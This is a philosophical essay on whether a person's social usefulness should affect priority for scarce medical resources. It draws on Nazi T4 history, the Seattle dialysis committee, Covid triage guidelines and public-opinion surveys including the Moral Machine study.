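The fairness objection may also apply to some private choices. Two people drowning in front of a passer-by plausibly have equal claims to her help, so if Brock is right, she owes each a chance of rescue. It is less clear that a particular child in India or Kenya has a claim on a particular donor in Oxford. If no child has such a claim, the donor can favour one programme over another without treating any child unfairly, and Mogensen's conclusion about ordinary donors is correct, though partly for a reason he does not give.

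### What judgments about cases can show

Kamm describes her method as imagining a case in detail, with an open mind, until some feature of it stands out. In *Off Her Trolley?*, a critical discussion of her work, Norcross reports that she advises against dismissing a judgment as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle. She recommends that we look for a different principle that accounts for all our judgments, and "be prepared to be surprised" by it. This can be useful, since she learned from the river case that an instrumental difference between people sometimes matters, which she would have missed if she had stopped at the Kantian principle.

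But Voorhoeve suggests to Kamm that even our sincere judgments about these cases may come from a habit. In real life we divide up responsibility, and each of us looks after the resource in our own charge, partly because we cannot predict what the people we help will do next. We may carry this habit into imaginary cases where it does not fit, because we know exactly what the doctor will do. Kamm answers that she can picture the doctor going straight from his own treatment to operate on the five, and the difference between the cases still seems real to her. That is some evidence against Voorhoeve's explanation, though people often fail to notice their own habits.

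Kamm does not think agreement would settle the matter either. When a psychologist told her that people in different cultures respond in similar ways to some well-known rescue cases, she pointed out that nearly everyone makes the same mistakes about probability. She wants a principle that expresses something important about persons, and accepts that we might find the true source of our judgments and decide it is not worth following.

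Even philosophers who have thought hard about the surgeon's case disagree about it. The table shows how their views apply to three ways of choosing between one patient and two.

| The other option | Kamm | Brock | Du Toit and Millum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients who need half a dose each | Save the two | Give the one a chance | Leave open |
| A runner who will take a share to someone else | Choose the runner | Give the one a chance | Same answer as for the half doses |
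| A surgeon who will operate on someone else | Unfair to choose the surgeon for his skill | Unfair, but enough good can outweigh it | Same answer as for the half doses |

Comparing two cases is more useful than telling another vivid story about a surgeon, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because people who disagree about both cases may still agree that the same verdict applies to each. Du Toit and Millum's half doses and Chappell's duplicator are comparisons of this kind. Anyone who wants to treat the surgeon differently has to explain why it matters that his patient needs an operation rather than the drug, and Kamm's appeal to the purpose of the drug does not explain this well.

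A person can still consistently insist on tossing a coin between the clerk and the surgeon. The American philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that we need not save the greater number, because nobody suffers the combined loss of several deaths. But he applied this even when everyone in danger needs the same drug. If the clerk should have an even chance against the surgeon and four patients, it is hard to see why he should not also have one against five people who each need a fifth of the dose.

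## Institutions that have ranked people by usefulness

We know what the surgeon in a philosopher's rescue case will do if she recovers, but in a real hospital or ministry somebody has to find out how useful a person will be, often by reading a form about someone they have never met. Doctors, officials and committees have done this many times over the past hundred years, mostly to decide whom to treat or how much money to pay, but in Nazi Germany to decide whom to kill.

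### Binding and Hoche

In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (*Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens*, 1920), the German professors Karl Binding, a jurist, and Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist, proposed that the law should permit the killing of certain incurable patients. Binding, who wrote the legal half, thought that some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. He contrasted young men lying dead on a battlefield, and hundreds of workers trapped by a mine explosion, with the care that patients receive in an asylum. He called some of these patients' lives not just worthless but "of negative value".

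Binding cited an earlier writer, Adolf Jost, who thought that the value of a life could fall below zero when a person suffers greatly and can do very little for others. This resembles the two-part utilitarian sum, although that sum still gives some positive value to the life of a contented patient who helps nobody. Binding ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live, and he proposed that a panel of a physician, a psychiatrist and a lawyer examine each application, as Lifton describes in *The Nazi Doctors*. In *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"*, Brody and Cooper therefore find that some points in the tract contradict what the Nazis later did and others foreshadow it.

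The safeguards did little to protect the patients Binding and Hoche had most in mind, because a rule against overriding a patient's will does not protect someone whom the doctors believe to have no will. According to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the "annihilation of life unworthy of life"*, from the website of Berlin's memorial to the victims, the two men held that "mentally dead" patients had neither the will to live nor the will to die, and called them "dead weight existences".

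### The T4 killings

In October 1939 Hitler signed a secret document allowing doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable, and backdated it to the first day of the war. Officials ran the programme from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, which gave it the code name T4. They sent forms to asylums and nursing homes, supposedly for a statistical survey.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Mentally and Physically Handicapped* prints an English version of the form that staff filled in for patients under the Nazi "euthanasia" program. Besides the diagnosis, staff had to describe exactly what work each patient did and how productive they were. The model answers were a field worker who "does not do much" and a "good skilled worker" in a locksmith's shop, while "housework" was too vague. The museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* explains that teams of three doctors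 then evaluated the forms, rarely seeing the patients, and marked a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life. Staff at six killing centres gassed the people the doctors chose, usually within hours of arrival, and sent the families an urn of ashes and a false cause of death. By the officials' own count, they killed 70,273 people in this way between January 1940 and August 1941.

After the war Karl Brandt, Hitler's doctor and one of the programme's two leaders, denied that patients' output had mattered. In Harvard Law School's transcript of his Nuremberg trial, he says that a patient's work was only evidence of how ill he was. The prosecutor showed him the instructions for the form, which covered people with certain illnesses who could not work or could do only mechanical tasks. The prosecutor then described two hypothetical men who had both had schizophrenia for five years, one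 of whom made alarm clocks while the other carved wooden bottle stoppers, and asked what this difference revealed about their illness. Brandt replied, "None whatsoever."

Patients' files also contradict Brandt. Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* reports a study of the Uchtspringe asylum by the historian Maike Rotzoll and her colleagues. They found that 54% of the victims had done no work, half of these because they were children, while every adult survivor had worked. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults* describes the same pattern across the programme. It adds that whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference to the selection, although the regime justified the killings partly as a way to rid the nation of hereditary disease. But officials killed all Jewish patients, whether or not they could work.

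Most of the victims were women, mainly because staff rated their capacity for work lower than the men's. The designers of the form wanted exact accounts of output and treated housework as a vague answer, so a woman who cleaned and mended all day may have looked less productive than a man at a lathe.

The officials also worked out what they had saved. A T4 statistician, Eduard Brandt, assumed that each victim would otherwise have lived another ten years at a cost of 3.50 Reichsmarks a day. Counting 360 days to the year, he arrived at:

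70,273 people × 3.50 × 360 × 10 = 885,439,800 Reichsmarks

He listed the food separately, including nearly 190 million kilograms of potatoes and 33,731,040 eggs. On his own assumption, the victims lost 702,730 years of life, but he did not count this as a cost. Schoolchildren had learned the same kind of accounting from mathematics books, in which one problem asked how many houses at 15,000 marks each the state could have built for the price of a 6-million-mark asylum. (The answer is 400.)

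In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, protested against the killings in a sermon. He argued that if people may kill their "unproductive" neighbours, nobody will be safe in old age, and disabled soldiers will have to fear coming home. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, but doctors and nurses resumed killing patients by starvation and drug overdose, and the victims came to include old people, survivors of bombing and foreign forced labourers. Psychiatrists from T4 also went to concentration camps to pick out prisoners too ill to work. Historians estimate that the programme killed about 250,000 people across all its phases.

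Galen's warning is a good objection to the claim that usefulness grounds moral worth, because it applies to anyone who will one day be ill or old. It also turned out to be partly accurate. But it appeals to his listeners' fears for themselves, and a patient who was disabled from birth had a claim not to be killed even if the officials could have promised to kill only such patients.

### Killing and choosing whom to treat

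The T4 doctors killed patients who would have gone on living if left alone, rather than choosing between patients who needed the same dose. The clerk, by contrast, dies of his illness, and a second dose would save him. The T4 officials would have had no use for a second dose, because the savings came from the patients' deaths.

Most people think the duty not to kill is much stricter than the duty to rescue, so they can consistently let usefulness decide between two patients and still forbid killing people who are of no use. Even a utilitarian who rejects this distinction can condemn the T4 programme for destroying 700,000 years of life. The programme is therefore a poor argument against the priority claim, which assumes the equal worth that T4 officials denied. It is more relevant to the grounding claim, since a skilled locksmith with schizophrenia was safe only as long as the asylum could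 use him.

Some cases lie between killing people and failing to save them. During the First World War, German officials gave asylum patients low priority for food and medical supplies, and many starved or died of disease. Germany was short of food, and the officials did not kill the patients directly. But the patients were locked in and could not look for food elsewhere, so the officials had more responsibility for their deaths than a passer-by who can save only one of two drowning people. Anyone who accepts the priority claim therefore has to say how low a priority it allows for a person of equal worth.

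### The Seattle committee

In January 1962 the American doctor Belding Scribner opened the world's first outpatient dialysis centre at Swedish Hospital in Seattle. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and without a transplant they need it for the rest of their lives. Du Toit and Millum report that the centre had room for 17 patients when about 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure each year. Doctors decided which patients were medically suitable, and a committee then chose among those patients.

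The committee began by excluding everyone over 45 and everyone who could not afford the treatment. For the rest, it considered age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, education, income, occupation, past performance and capacity to help others in future. It favoured parents, educated people and people with jobs. The journalist Shana Alexander described its work in *Life* magazine that November. Its seven members were anonymous volunteers, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader. One of them took a candidate's activity in his church as a sign of good character.

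These criteria measure several different things. Counting dependants captures indirect benefits, since a patient's children need him. Past performance and churchgoing are closer to merit, while income partly measured whether a patient could pay the bill. A respectable candidate could do well without being especially useful to anyone.

In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier accused the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients of judging people by its own middle-class values, favoring activities such as scouting and Sunday school. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau, who lived alone in a cabin and went to jail rather than pay a tax, would have made a poor impression on the committee's banker. His essay on civil disobedience later influenced Gandhi and Martin Luther King, so the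 committee might have misjudged his usefulness.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended a more careful version of the practice in 1969. He would first narrow the field, mainly by asking who was likely to benefit, then compare the remaining patients by their chances of success, life expectancy, family responsibilities, likely future contributions and past services. He thought society invests a scarce resource in the patient it saves, and may therefore consider the return. But he didn't trust the comparison to identify a single winner, so he would hold a lottery among the patients who ranked highest. A committee using this method would have avoided the worst false precision, though a nonconformist like Thoreau might have ranked too low to enter the lottery.

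Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that doctors should use a lottery or order of arrival to choose among patients whom treatment would help. He compared this to God's indiscriminate care for human beings. Ramsey allowed exceptions when a community has a single urgent purpose, as when the survivors in a lifeboat need someone who can row, or when doctors after a disaster first treat the injured people who can help the others. He did not think a city in peacetime had any such purpose by which to rank its citizens.

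The same year, James Childress, another American religious ethicist, argued that ranking patients by their contributions reduces them to their social roles. He also thought patients would trust their doctors more easily if selection was random. In the textbook he later wrote with Tom Beauchamp, he accepted giving priority in an emergency to people with essential roles. Critics of the Seattle committee could therefore accept priority for useful patients, provided that a patient's role was clear and urgently needed.

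Du Toit and Millum divide the committee's opponents into those who thought choosing patients by social worth violated equality and those who accepted that social worth was relevant but expected judging it to do more harm than good. The committee's bias supports the second objection. It is less relevant to the first, because if choosing by usefulness violates equality, a perfectly informed and unprejudiced committee would have violated it just as much. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone who needed dialysis, which ended the need for committees but did not settle whether they should have considered social worth.

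### Organs for transplant

There are still not enough organs for transplant, but the United States does not use a committee like Seattle's to allocate them. According to Du Toit and Millum, the national rules in 2014 considered only direct benefits to the recipient. The system matched organs with patients by factors such as blood and tissue type, then considered how urgently each patient needed a transplant, how well they were likely to do with it, how long they had waited and how far away they were. Du Toit and Millum found similar policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

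One criterion does concern what patients have done for others, giving some priority to people who have donated an organ and later need one. Under the lung rules that took effect in March 2023, past donation is worth up to 5 points out of 100, compared with 25 for medical urgency and 25 for expected survival. Israel went further with a 2008 law that favours people who have signed a donor card.

These rules give patients points for donating, not for general usefulness. An unemployed man who gave his brother a kidney gets points for it, but a surgeon gets none for saving hundreds of lives. The main reason seems to be reciprocity, although the rules may also encourage people to donate. They avoid most of Seattle's difficulties because a hospital can check whether someone has given a kidney without judging his character.

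### Putting a price on a life

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example by rebuilding a dangerous junction. The human capital method values a life by the future earnings lost when a person dies, with a discount applied to future income. Some economists subtracted what the person would have consumed, to find the net loss to everyone else.

| Person | Yearly earnings | Yearly spending | Years left | Total earnings | Earnings minus spending |
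|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | £100,000 | £60,000 | 20 | £2,000,000 | £800,000 |
| Mother looking after her children at home | £0 | £15,000 | 40 | £0 | −£600,000 |
| Retired clerk | £0 | £15,000 | 20 | £0 | −£300,000 |

The mother does worse than the clerk in the last column because she has longer to live. The column counts her death as a saving, though it would be a loss to her children. In the 1960s the American economist Dorothy Rice corrected for part of this by valuing housework at a domestic servant's wage, but the clerk's quiet life has no market wage, so his monetary value is still negative. In 2001 the tobacco company Philip Morris had to apologise for a report it had commissioned, which found that the Czech government made a net gain from smoking, partly because smokers died before collecting much of their pensions.

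An economist can use these figures without believing that the clerk's life has negative worth, since they measure how a death affects national income. They become a problem when officials use them to decide whose death to prevent, because the officials would then mend the road to the business district before the road to the old people's home. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed asking instead what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and British transport officials adopted this approach for road deaths in 1988. Rich people would pay more, so this method could also rank lives, but the officials avoided that by using one average figure for everyone.

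Courts still base damages partly on lost earnings, and so did the fund that the United States Congress set up for victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks. The law required Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, to consider each victim's economic loss. He added the same $250,000 for every person killed, and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant. The awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to about $7.1 million.

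Compensating a banker's family for losing more income than a dishwasher's family does not imply that the banker mattered more. But many families took the awards as judgments of their relatives' worth, and some asked Feinberg why a firefighter was worth less than a banker. In *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), he concluded that every family should have received the same amount. When he distributed donations after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, he gave the families of the dead equal amounts. Equal payments avoid the insult, but payments based on need would do more for a poor family with five children.

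In 2013 the British government came close to counting patients' productivity when deciding which drugs the National Health Service should pay for. It asked NICE, which advises on those decisions, to take account of "wider societal benefits". The Department of Health had a method for estimating what patients of a given age, sex and illness would produce, minus what they would consume. NICE's leaders worried that this would count against older people. They proposed to consider how much healthy life an illness takes away instead, but dropped the plan in 2014 after a public consultation. The department's calculation was much the same as the one in the last column of the table. It would have assigned a social cost to a drug that let the clerk live longer, and counted his food as part of his consumption.

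### Intensive care in the pandemic

In early 2020 doctors in several countries expected to have more Covid-19 patients than ventilators. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 early guidelines for intensive care from 13 countries, not including the United States. Thirteen of the 21 expressly aimed to do the most good for the greatest number, but the criteria were mainly medical, such as a patient's chance of survival. The guidelines gave doctors little or no advice on what to do when criteria conflicted.

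A guideline from Spain's society of intensive-care doctors, one of the 21, included the patient's social value as a criterion. Spain's health ministry, whose guidance is also in the review, told doctors not to discriminate on any ground other than a patient's clinical situation and expected survival. *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions* (Cordeiro-Rodrigues, 2022) reports four objections to the society's criterion: people disagree about who has social value, doctors have no training in judging it, patients might stop trusting doctors, and vague criteria make it easy to discriminate.

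Cordeiro-Rodrigues, a philosopher at Hunan University, replies that medical criteria have the same faults. Early in the pandemic, nobody could say whether a healthy patient over eighty was more likely to survive than an obese, diabetic patient under thirty. Poor people and members of ethnic minorities are often in worse health because of the lives they have had to lead, so choosing the patients most likely to survive also discriminates against them. He thinks the public would readily understand why a country's chief medical adviser came first, but would find it harder to see why a patient with diabetes should come before one with cancer. He therefore wants committees to judge social value by "operative public values", the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's term for the values that most members of a society share.

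He is right that bias alone does not distinguish social value from survival. If a biased measure were enough to refute a criterion, doctors could not consider a patient's chances of survival either. The usual response to a biased medical test is to correct it, and someone who accepts the priority claim can propose correcting biased measures of usefulness too. But a hospital that used both criteria might penalize a poor patient twice, for being ill and for having a low-status job.

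He also goes well beyond usefulness. He defines social value to include people's morality and moral status as well as their contributions, and he would give low priority to people convicted of rape or arson. A convicted arsonist could be the only person who knows how to repair the hospital's oxygen supply, so giving arsonists low priority is a judgment of merit and comes close to the ranking claim. Shared values don't protect everyone either. The members of the Seattle committee probably thought most of their neighbours shared their respect for churchgoers with steady jobs.

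Hulsbergen, Eijkholt and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, written for Europe's neurosurgical societies, advise doctors not to consider a patient's benefit to society in general, because such judgments are subjective and could be unfair to disabled and chronically ill people. They make an exception for health workers because treating them quickly helps the hospital treat others, denying good care to people who have exposed themselves to infection is unfair, and infected staff may infect their patients. In their example, a neurosurgeon gets a ventilator before an accountant. That may be correct, but most of the paper's writers were neurosurgeons, and the Seattle committee also favoured people much like its own members.

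The argument about infection is stronger for giving staff early tests and vaccines than for giving them ventilators, since a doctor on a ventilator is no longer seeing patients. The argument about exposure rests on reciprocity, so only the argument about treating others depends on the worker's future usefulness. Lavazza and Garasic (2022), in *What if some patients are more "important" than others?*, quote scholars who doubt this last argument, because a doctor who has barely survived Covid-19 may not regain her strength in time to save anyone during the pandemic. The scholars add that someone who keeps the electricity running may not contribute more than someone who looks after friends and family.

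This objection depends on timing. In its 2005 plan for pandemic influenza, the United States health department put health workers and the makers of vaccines and medicines first in line for vaccination. A vaccinated nurse can keep working the same week, so the doubt about recovery does not apply to her, and her job is easy to check. The bad judgments in Seattle and elsewhere are therefore a strong reason to distrust committees that assess whole lives, but a much weaker reason to refuse a nurse an early vaccine.

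Lavazza and Garasic consider "important" patients, such as Marie Curie or Franklin Roosevelt, who might not qualify for a ventilator on medical grounds. They doubt that anyone can compare contributions fairly, and cite the worldwide mourning for the basketball player Kobe Bryant as a warning to academics who would rank a philosopher above him. They propose letting other patients voluntarily give up their places for such a patient. Nobody would then lose a ventilator for being unimportant, though a frightened patient might not feel entirely free to refuse someone famous.

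### Sweden's human-dignity principle

Swedish law instead excludes some considerations in advance. In 1997, parliament adopted an ethical platform for health care with three principles in order of priority. The first is the human-dignity principle, under which everyone has equal value and the same right regardless of personal characteristics and functions in society. The second is need and solidarity, and the third is cost-effectiveness. Juth (2025), in *Människovärde i medicinsk etik*, argues that the first principle means less than it seems to. A person with diabetes has a claim to insulin that a person without diabetes does not, so "the same right" cannot mean the same treatment for everyone.

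Juth reads the principle as a rule to treat like cases alike, combined with a list of differences that do not justify unequal treatment. The rule has almost no content by itself, since a racist could accept it and insist that race is a relevant difference. The principle therefore gets most of its content from the list, which includes sex, ethnicity, religion, social and economic position, age in years and past way of life. The king of Sweden and a homeless man with the same needs and prospects should have the same priority.

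Juth finds no defence in the platform for some items on the list that need one. Norway and the Netherlands allow doctors to consider age on grounds of justice, because a 20-year-old who dies has had far less life than an 80-year-old. In 2007 Sweden's centre for research on priorities suggested considering whether patients were responsible for their illness, but the government did not change the platform. Juth argues that people who believe in equal worth can disagree about whether age and responsibility should count.

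The same applies to the phrase "functions in society". Taken literally, it forbids a Swedish doctor to give the surgeon priority over the clerk, however many patients are waiting for the surgeon. But this prohibition does not follow from the preceding words about equal value, which a doctor who holds the priority claim also accepts. To show that this doctor is wrong, the Swedish lawmakers would need an argument that the priority is unfair to the clerk, or evidence that doctors who consider patients' jobs end up favouring people like themselves.

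## What surveys and experiments show about ordinary judgments

Most people seem to agree with Sweden's lawmakers that a patient's function in society should not decide who gets treated. They are more divided about whether parents and carers should get priority. When researchers make them choose between two strangers' lives, they tend to save an executive rather than a homeless person.

### Contributors, parents and carers

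In 1992 the psychologists Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock published research on how people would share out scarce organs, AIDS drugs and low-income housing. Mogensen reports that their subjects rated giving priority to people who contribute more to the community at −2.18 on average, on a scale from −8 (extremely inappropriate) to +8 (extremely appropriate). This could mean that most subjects mildly disapproved, or that they were sharply divided. If half had chosen −8 and the other half +4, the average would have been −2.

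John McKie and Jeff Richardson's *Social preferences for the inclusion of indirect benefits* (2011) reports two pilot surveys in Australia about Medicare, the national health scheme. According to the figures Mogensen cites, 87% of respondents strongly disagreed with giving higher priority to people who contribute more to society, but only 39.2% strongly disagreed with giving it to parents of young children.

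The gap matters because both policies are based on indirect benefits. Anyone who thinks doctors should consider only the patient in front of them has to reject both, since neither the child nor the employer is the patient. At least 47.8% of respondents (87 − 39.2) strongly opposed favouring contributors but did not strongly oppose favouring parents. Some of them may have mildly opposed favouring parents, but they evidently did not think the two policies equally bad.

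McKie and Richardson also asked about people who pay a lot of tax, and found little support for giving them priority for general services, organ transplants or very expensive drugs. Support rose significantly in the follow-up survey, which described the benefits to others as certain, identifiable and related to health, and spelled out what the community would lose by ignoring them. The answers also suggested that people doubted whether the government would spend the extra tax well, or that they preferred health benefits to other kinds. Philosophers can stipulate that the surgeon will save four patients, but survey respondents may not believe that a rich man's taxes will reach a hospital. Part of the opposition is therefore to the prediction that others will benefit, rather than to the principle of giving priority to people who benefit others.

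A German survey distinguishes more kinds of usefulness. For *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions* (Diederich, Swait and Wirsik, 2012), interviewers asked a representative sample of 2,031 adults in 2009 whether it was justifiable to give various groups of patients priority over all others, who might then have to wait or receive less.

| Patients | Said priority was justifiable |
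|---|---|
| With a life-threatening illness | 93.7% |
| With children | 46.4% |
| With social responsibilities, such as caring for relatives | 31.4% |
| Of working age | 14.4% |
| Active in the community, such as volunteers | 5.9% |
| With a high level of professional responsibility | 5.8% |
| Unemployed | 4.8% |
| With a high income | 1.6% |

These answers help to show whether the Australian gap reflects a dislike of rewarding merit, as Mogensen thinks, or concern for dependants who urgently need the patient. If people only disliked rewarding merit, they should object to favouring carers about as much as volunteers, since caring for a sick relative and volunteering in the community are both admirable. But carers got five times as much support as volunteers. Mogensen could reply that meritocracies reward talent and productivity instead of kindness, but then volunteers should have done better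 than executives, and they did not. The sick relative's need therefore seems to explain more of the gap than a dislike of rewarding merit does. People also gave little weight to past payments. Few would favour patients of working age, although, as *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?* points out, these patients largely finance the German system.

### From general questions to particular patients

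Diederich and colleagues then showed the same people four sets of three imaginary patients and asked whom to treat first and whom last in each set. The descriptions covered how ill the patients were, their quality of life, age, family, occupation and lifestyle. The seriousness of the illness accounted for half of the total influence on people's choices, family for 7.9% and occupation for 4.6%. Nearly half the sample had approved of priority for parents, but a patient's family made little difference once people also knew how ill everyone was. The two results are consistent, because the earlier, general question gave people nothing to weigh against being a parent.

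People slightly favoured patients with low-status jobs or none. In the researchers' statistical model, if three patients differed only in occupation, people would put the one with the lowest status first 35% of the time and the one with the highest status first 32% of the time. The high-status group included lawyers and chief executives as well as doctors, so this is not a clean test of our surgeon's case, but it does not support the view that the public secretly wants to treat important people first.

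In the model, having dependants raised a single patient's score by about 0.08 and the score of a patient with a partner by about 0.04. For comparison, being severely rather than mildly ill raised a patient's score by nearly 1. We would expect dependants to matter more for single patients if people were considering who else could look after the children, just as the surgeon's usefulness depends on whether a colleague could replace her. But the estimates are too imprecise for us to be confident that the difference is real.

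The largest survey of this kind asked people in 28 countries about two equally sick patients waiting for heart surgery, only one of whom had a young child. Respondents could put either patient first or say that having a child should make no difference. Rogge and Kittel (2016), in *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, analysed 36,199 answers, leaving out the very few that favoured the childless patient. They found that 39.7% favoured the parent and the rest thought having a child should make no difference. Support for the parent ranged from 19% in the Netherlands to 73% in the Philippines.

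Self-interest had some influence. With other characteristics held constant, support was 6 percentage points higher among people who had a young child at home. On a similar question about smoking, 47% of non-smokers but only 25% of smokers would give a non-smoker priority. The neurosurgeons who preferred a neurosurgeon to an accountant fit the same pattern.

### Breaking ties in a pandemic

Surveys usually give people little time to think. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, instead gave 47 people who did not work in health care a day of training in May 2022. A week later, the participants spent four hours online deliberating about how hospitals should choose between Covid-19 patients with the same chance of surviving intensive care.

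The participants liked social value least of all the tiebreakers. They thought it was subjective and likely to lead to discrimination. They also thought it was unfair, because people do not all have the same opportunities. Yet some made an exception for pregnant women, because two lives were at stake, and for people who look after children or vulnerable adults. One participant asked about carers, "if you're not there, who will take care of them?" Participants most liked favouring younger patients, who had not yet lived through all the stages of life.

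Priority for health workers came somewhere in the middle. Many participants accepted it because staff who recovered might save others, even though nobody could guarantee that they would return to work. Few accepted it as reciprocity for the risks staff had taken. The American organ rules do the opposite, giving points to past donors but none to surgeons for their future usefulness. One participant objected that favoring health workers because they save others was just social value under another name. That is a fair point about the reasoning, since both count benefits to third parties. Another replied in effect that the care staff provide sets them apart, especially in a pandemic.

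The participants also disagreed about drawing lots, which most would use only as a last resort. One thought the word "lottery" inhuman when lives were at stake. Others rejected the idea at first but changed their minds during the process, because a lottery gives everyone the same chance and leaves no room for social factors. A survey that offered no lottery, or gave people ten seconds to consider one, would have recorded these participants as opponents.

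Forty-seven volunteers cannot represent two provinces, but some other consultations had similar results. Calderon Ramirez and colleagues cite a deliberation in Thailand whose participants also thought it unfair to consider social value. In another consultation, members of the public were willing to give health workers priority, but health professionals disagreed. This is some evidence against the suspicion that giving health workers priority is only professional self-interest.

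### Executives and homeless people

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks who should die. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each accident had two possible outcomes, which could differ in several ways at once, such as how many people died, their age, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers worked out how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared. Visitors most strongly preferred to save human beings over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Less strongly but still clearly, they preferred to save executives over homeless people.

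These visitors were probably not thinking about usefulness. They spared doctors more often than executives, which fits a concern for usefulness, but they also spared criminals less often than dogs, which looks more like blame. The preference for high-status characters was also much weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and much stronger in a group of largely Latin American ones. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors tended to treat rich and poor characters more differently. Visitors may simply have absorbed their own society's ranking of people, much as Hobbes thought a person's price depends on what others will give.

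Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website never let people say they wanted equal treatment. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain what policy the cars should follow. One group had to choose which kind of person to save, and 87.7% chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. In another study, the third option was for cars to decide whom to kill without considering personal features, and 84.7% wanted the cars to ignore status.

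In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues point out that the third option, as first worded, was the only option that did not mention killing. An equally accurate wording would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray mentioned killing in the third option, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues add that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when judging the accidents. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results.

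After judging 13 accidents, visitors could set a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the preference for saving the young remained strong. The slider settings clearly differed from the earlier choices only on social status. People had favoured executives when judging accidents, but when asked directly, they most often chose to treat high and low status equally.

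Awad and colleagues suspect that the preference for executives reflects an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on. If so, visitors endorse their preference for children but reject the one for executives, so their choices on the website are poor evidence that people accept the ranking claim. Another explanation is that people judge a single accident as a rescuer would, but set a slider as if they were writing public policy, where they apply stricter standards of equality. This would fit Mogensen's view that the setting matters, but it does not explain why people applied stricter standards to status and not to age.

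People's choices also depend on how researchers group the patients. Gretchen Chapman and two colleagues asked people to allocate six kidneys among twelve patients, according to Rutgers' *Who Gets a Transplant Organ?* People tended to spread the kidneys across groups of patients, but made more medically efficient choices when they allocated them to individuals. Someone who says that workers and pensioners should get equal shares may therefore still choose the worker when comparing two patients.

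### Are some children's lives worth more?

These studies measure judgments about who should be treated or spared, not about whose life is worth more. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy (2014) asked about value more directly in *Valuing different human lives*. In a series of experiments, they found that people regard older children's lives as more valuable than younger children's. Of the explanations they tested, the main one was that older children have more meaningful relationships with other people.

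This is closer to the ranking claim than any of the survey results, and it would suggest that a hermit's life is worth less. But having meaningful relationships is different from being useful. A ten-year-old with close friends does not help them the way a surgeon helps her patients, and the friendships are good for her too. It is also unclear what people mean by the value of a life. They may mean that an older child loses more by dying, or that more people would grieve for her. Neither implies that a toddler's earache matters less than an older child's.

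Researchers could test this by asking about pain as well as death, and some have begun to do so for age. In *Do you really want to see a 2-year-old suffer?*, a 2025 study, 41 Australians thought aloud while choosing between treatments for adults and for younger people. Some treatments extended life, and others relieved pain or improved mobility or mental health. The researchers found eleven themes in the participants' reasoning, much of which a single average would hide. A related Australian protocol, *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, is designed to compare people who must prefer one group of patients with people who may call the groups equivalent, an option Bigman and Gray wanted studies to offer.

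The same design would work for usefulness. Researchers could ask about the surgeon's headache as well as her fatal illness, since people who accept only the priority claim should not mind who gets the aspirin. Without such questions, we cannot tell which claim a person who saves the surgeon accepts.

### What a majority can settle

Public opinion is direct evidence about some of the arguments for ignoring usefulness. Hare's kind of utilitarian needs to know whether patients would fear hospitals that favoured useful people, and strong opposition suggests they would. Organ donors may also stop donating if they dislike how doctors choose recipients. Opinion matters even more on Mogensen's account, because he is inclined to think that a demeaning policy is wrong only if someone takes offence. But the Australian figure of 87% does not measure offence. Respondents may have felt insulted, thought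 the policy unfair, or distrusted the officials who would run it. To test Mogensen's theory, researchers would have to ask people what they think such a policy implies about the patients it passes over, and compare answers across countries with different health systems.

Opinion surveys cannot show that people have equal worth, even when 97.9% of a sample choose equal treatment. Rogge and Kittel warn that a majority in favour of ranking patients would not remove the ethical problem, and the same must hold for a majority against it. Anyone who defends the clerk by citing surveys would have to abandon him if later surveys went the other way. In many slave-owning towns, most free inhabitants would presumably have said that slaves mattered less.

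Differences between countries also suggest that priority for treatment is separate from moral worth. Giving a mother priority for heart surgery could reasonably be popular in Manila and unpopular in Amsterdam, since Brock may be right that societies can settle such matters differently by fair democratic procedures. But it would be very odd if her moral worth depended on which city she was in.
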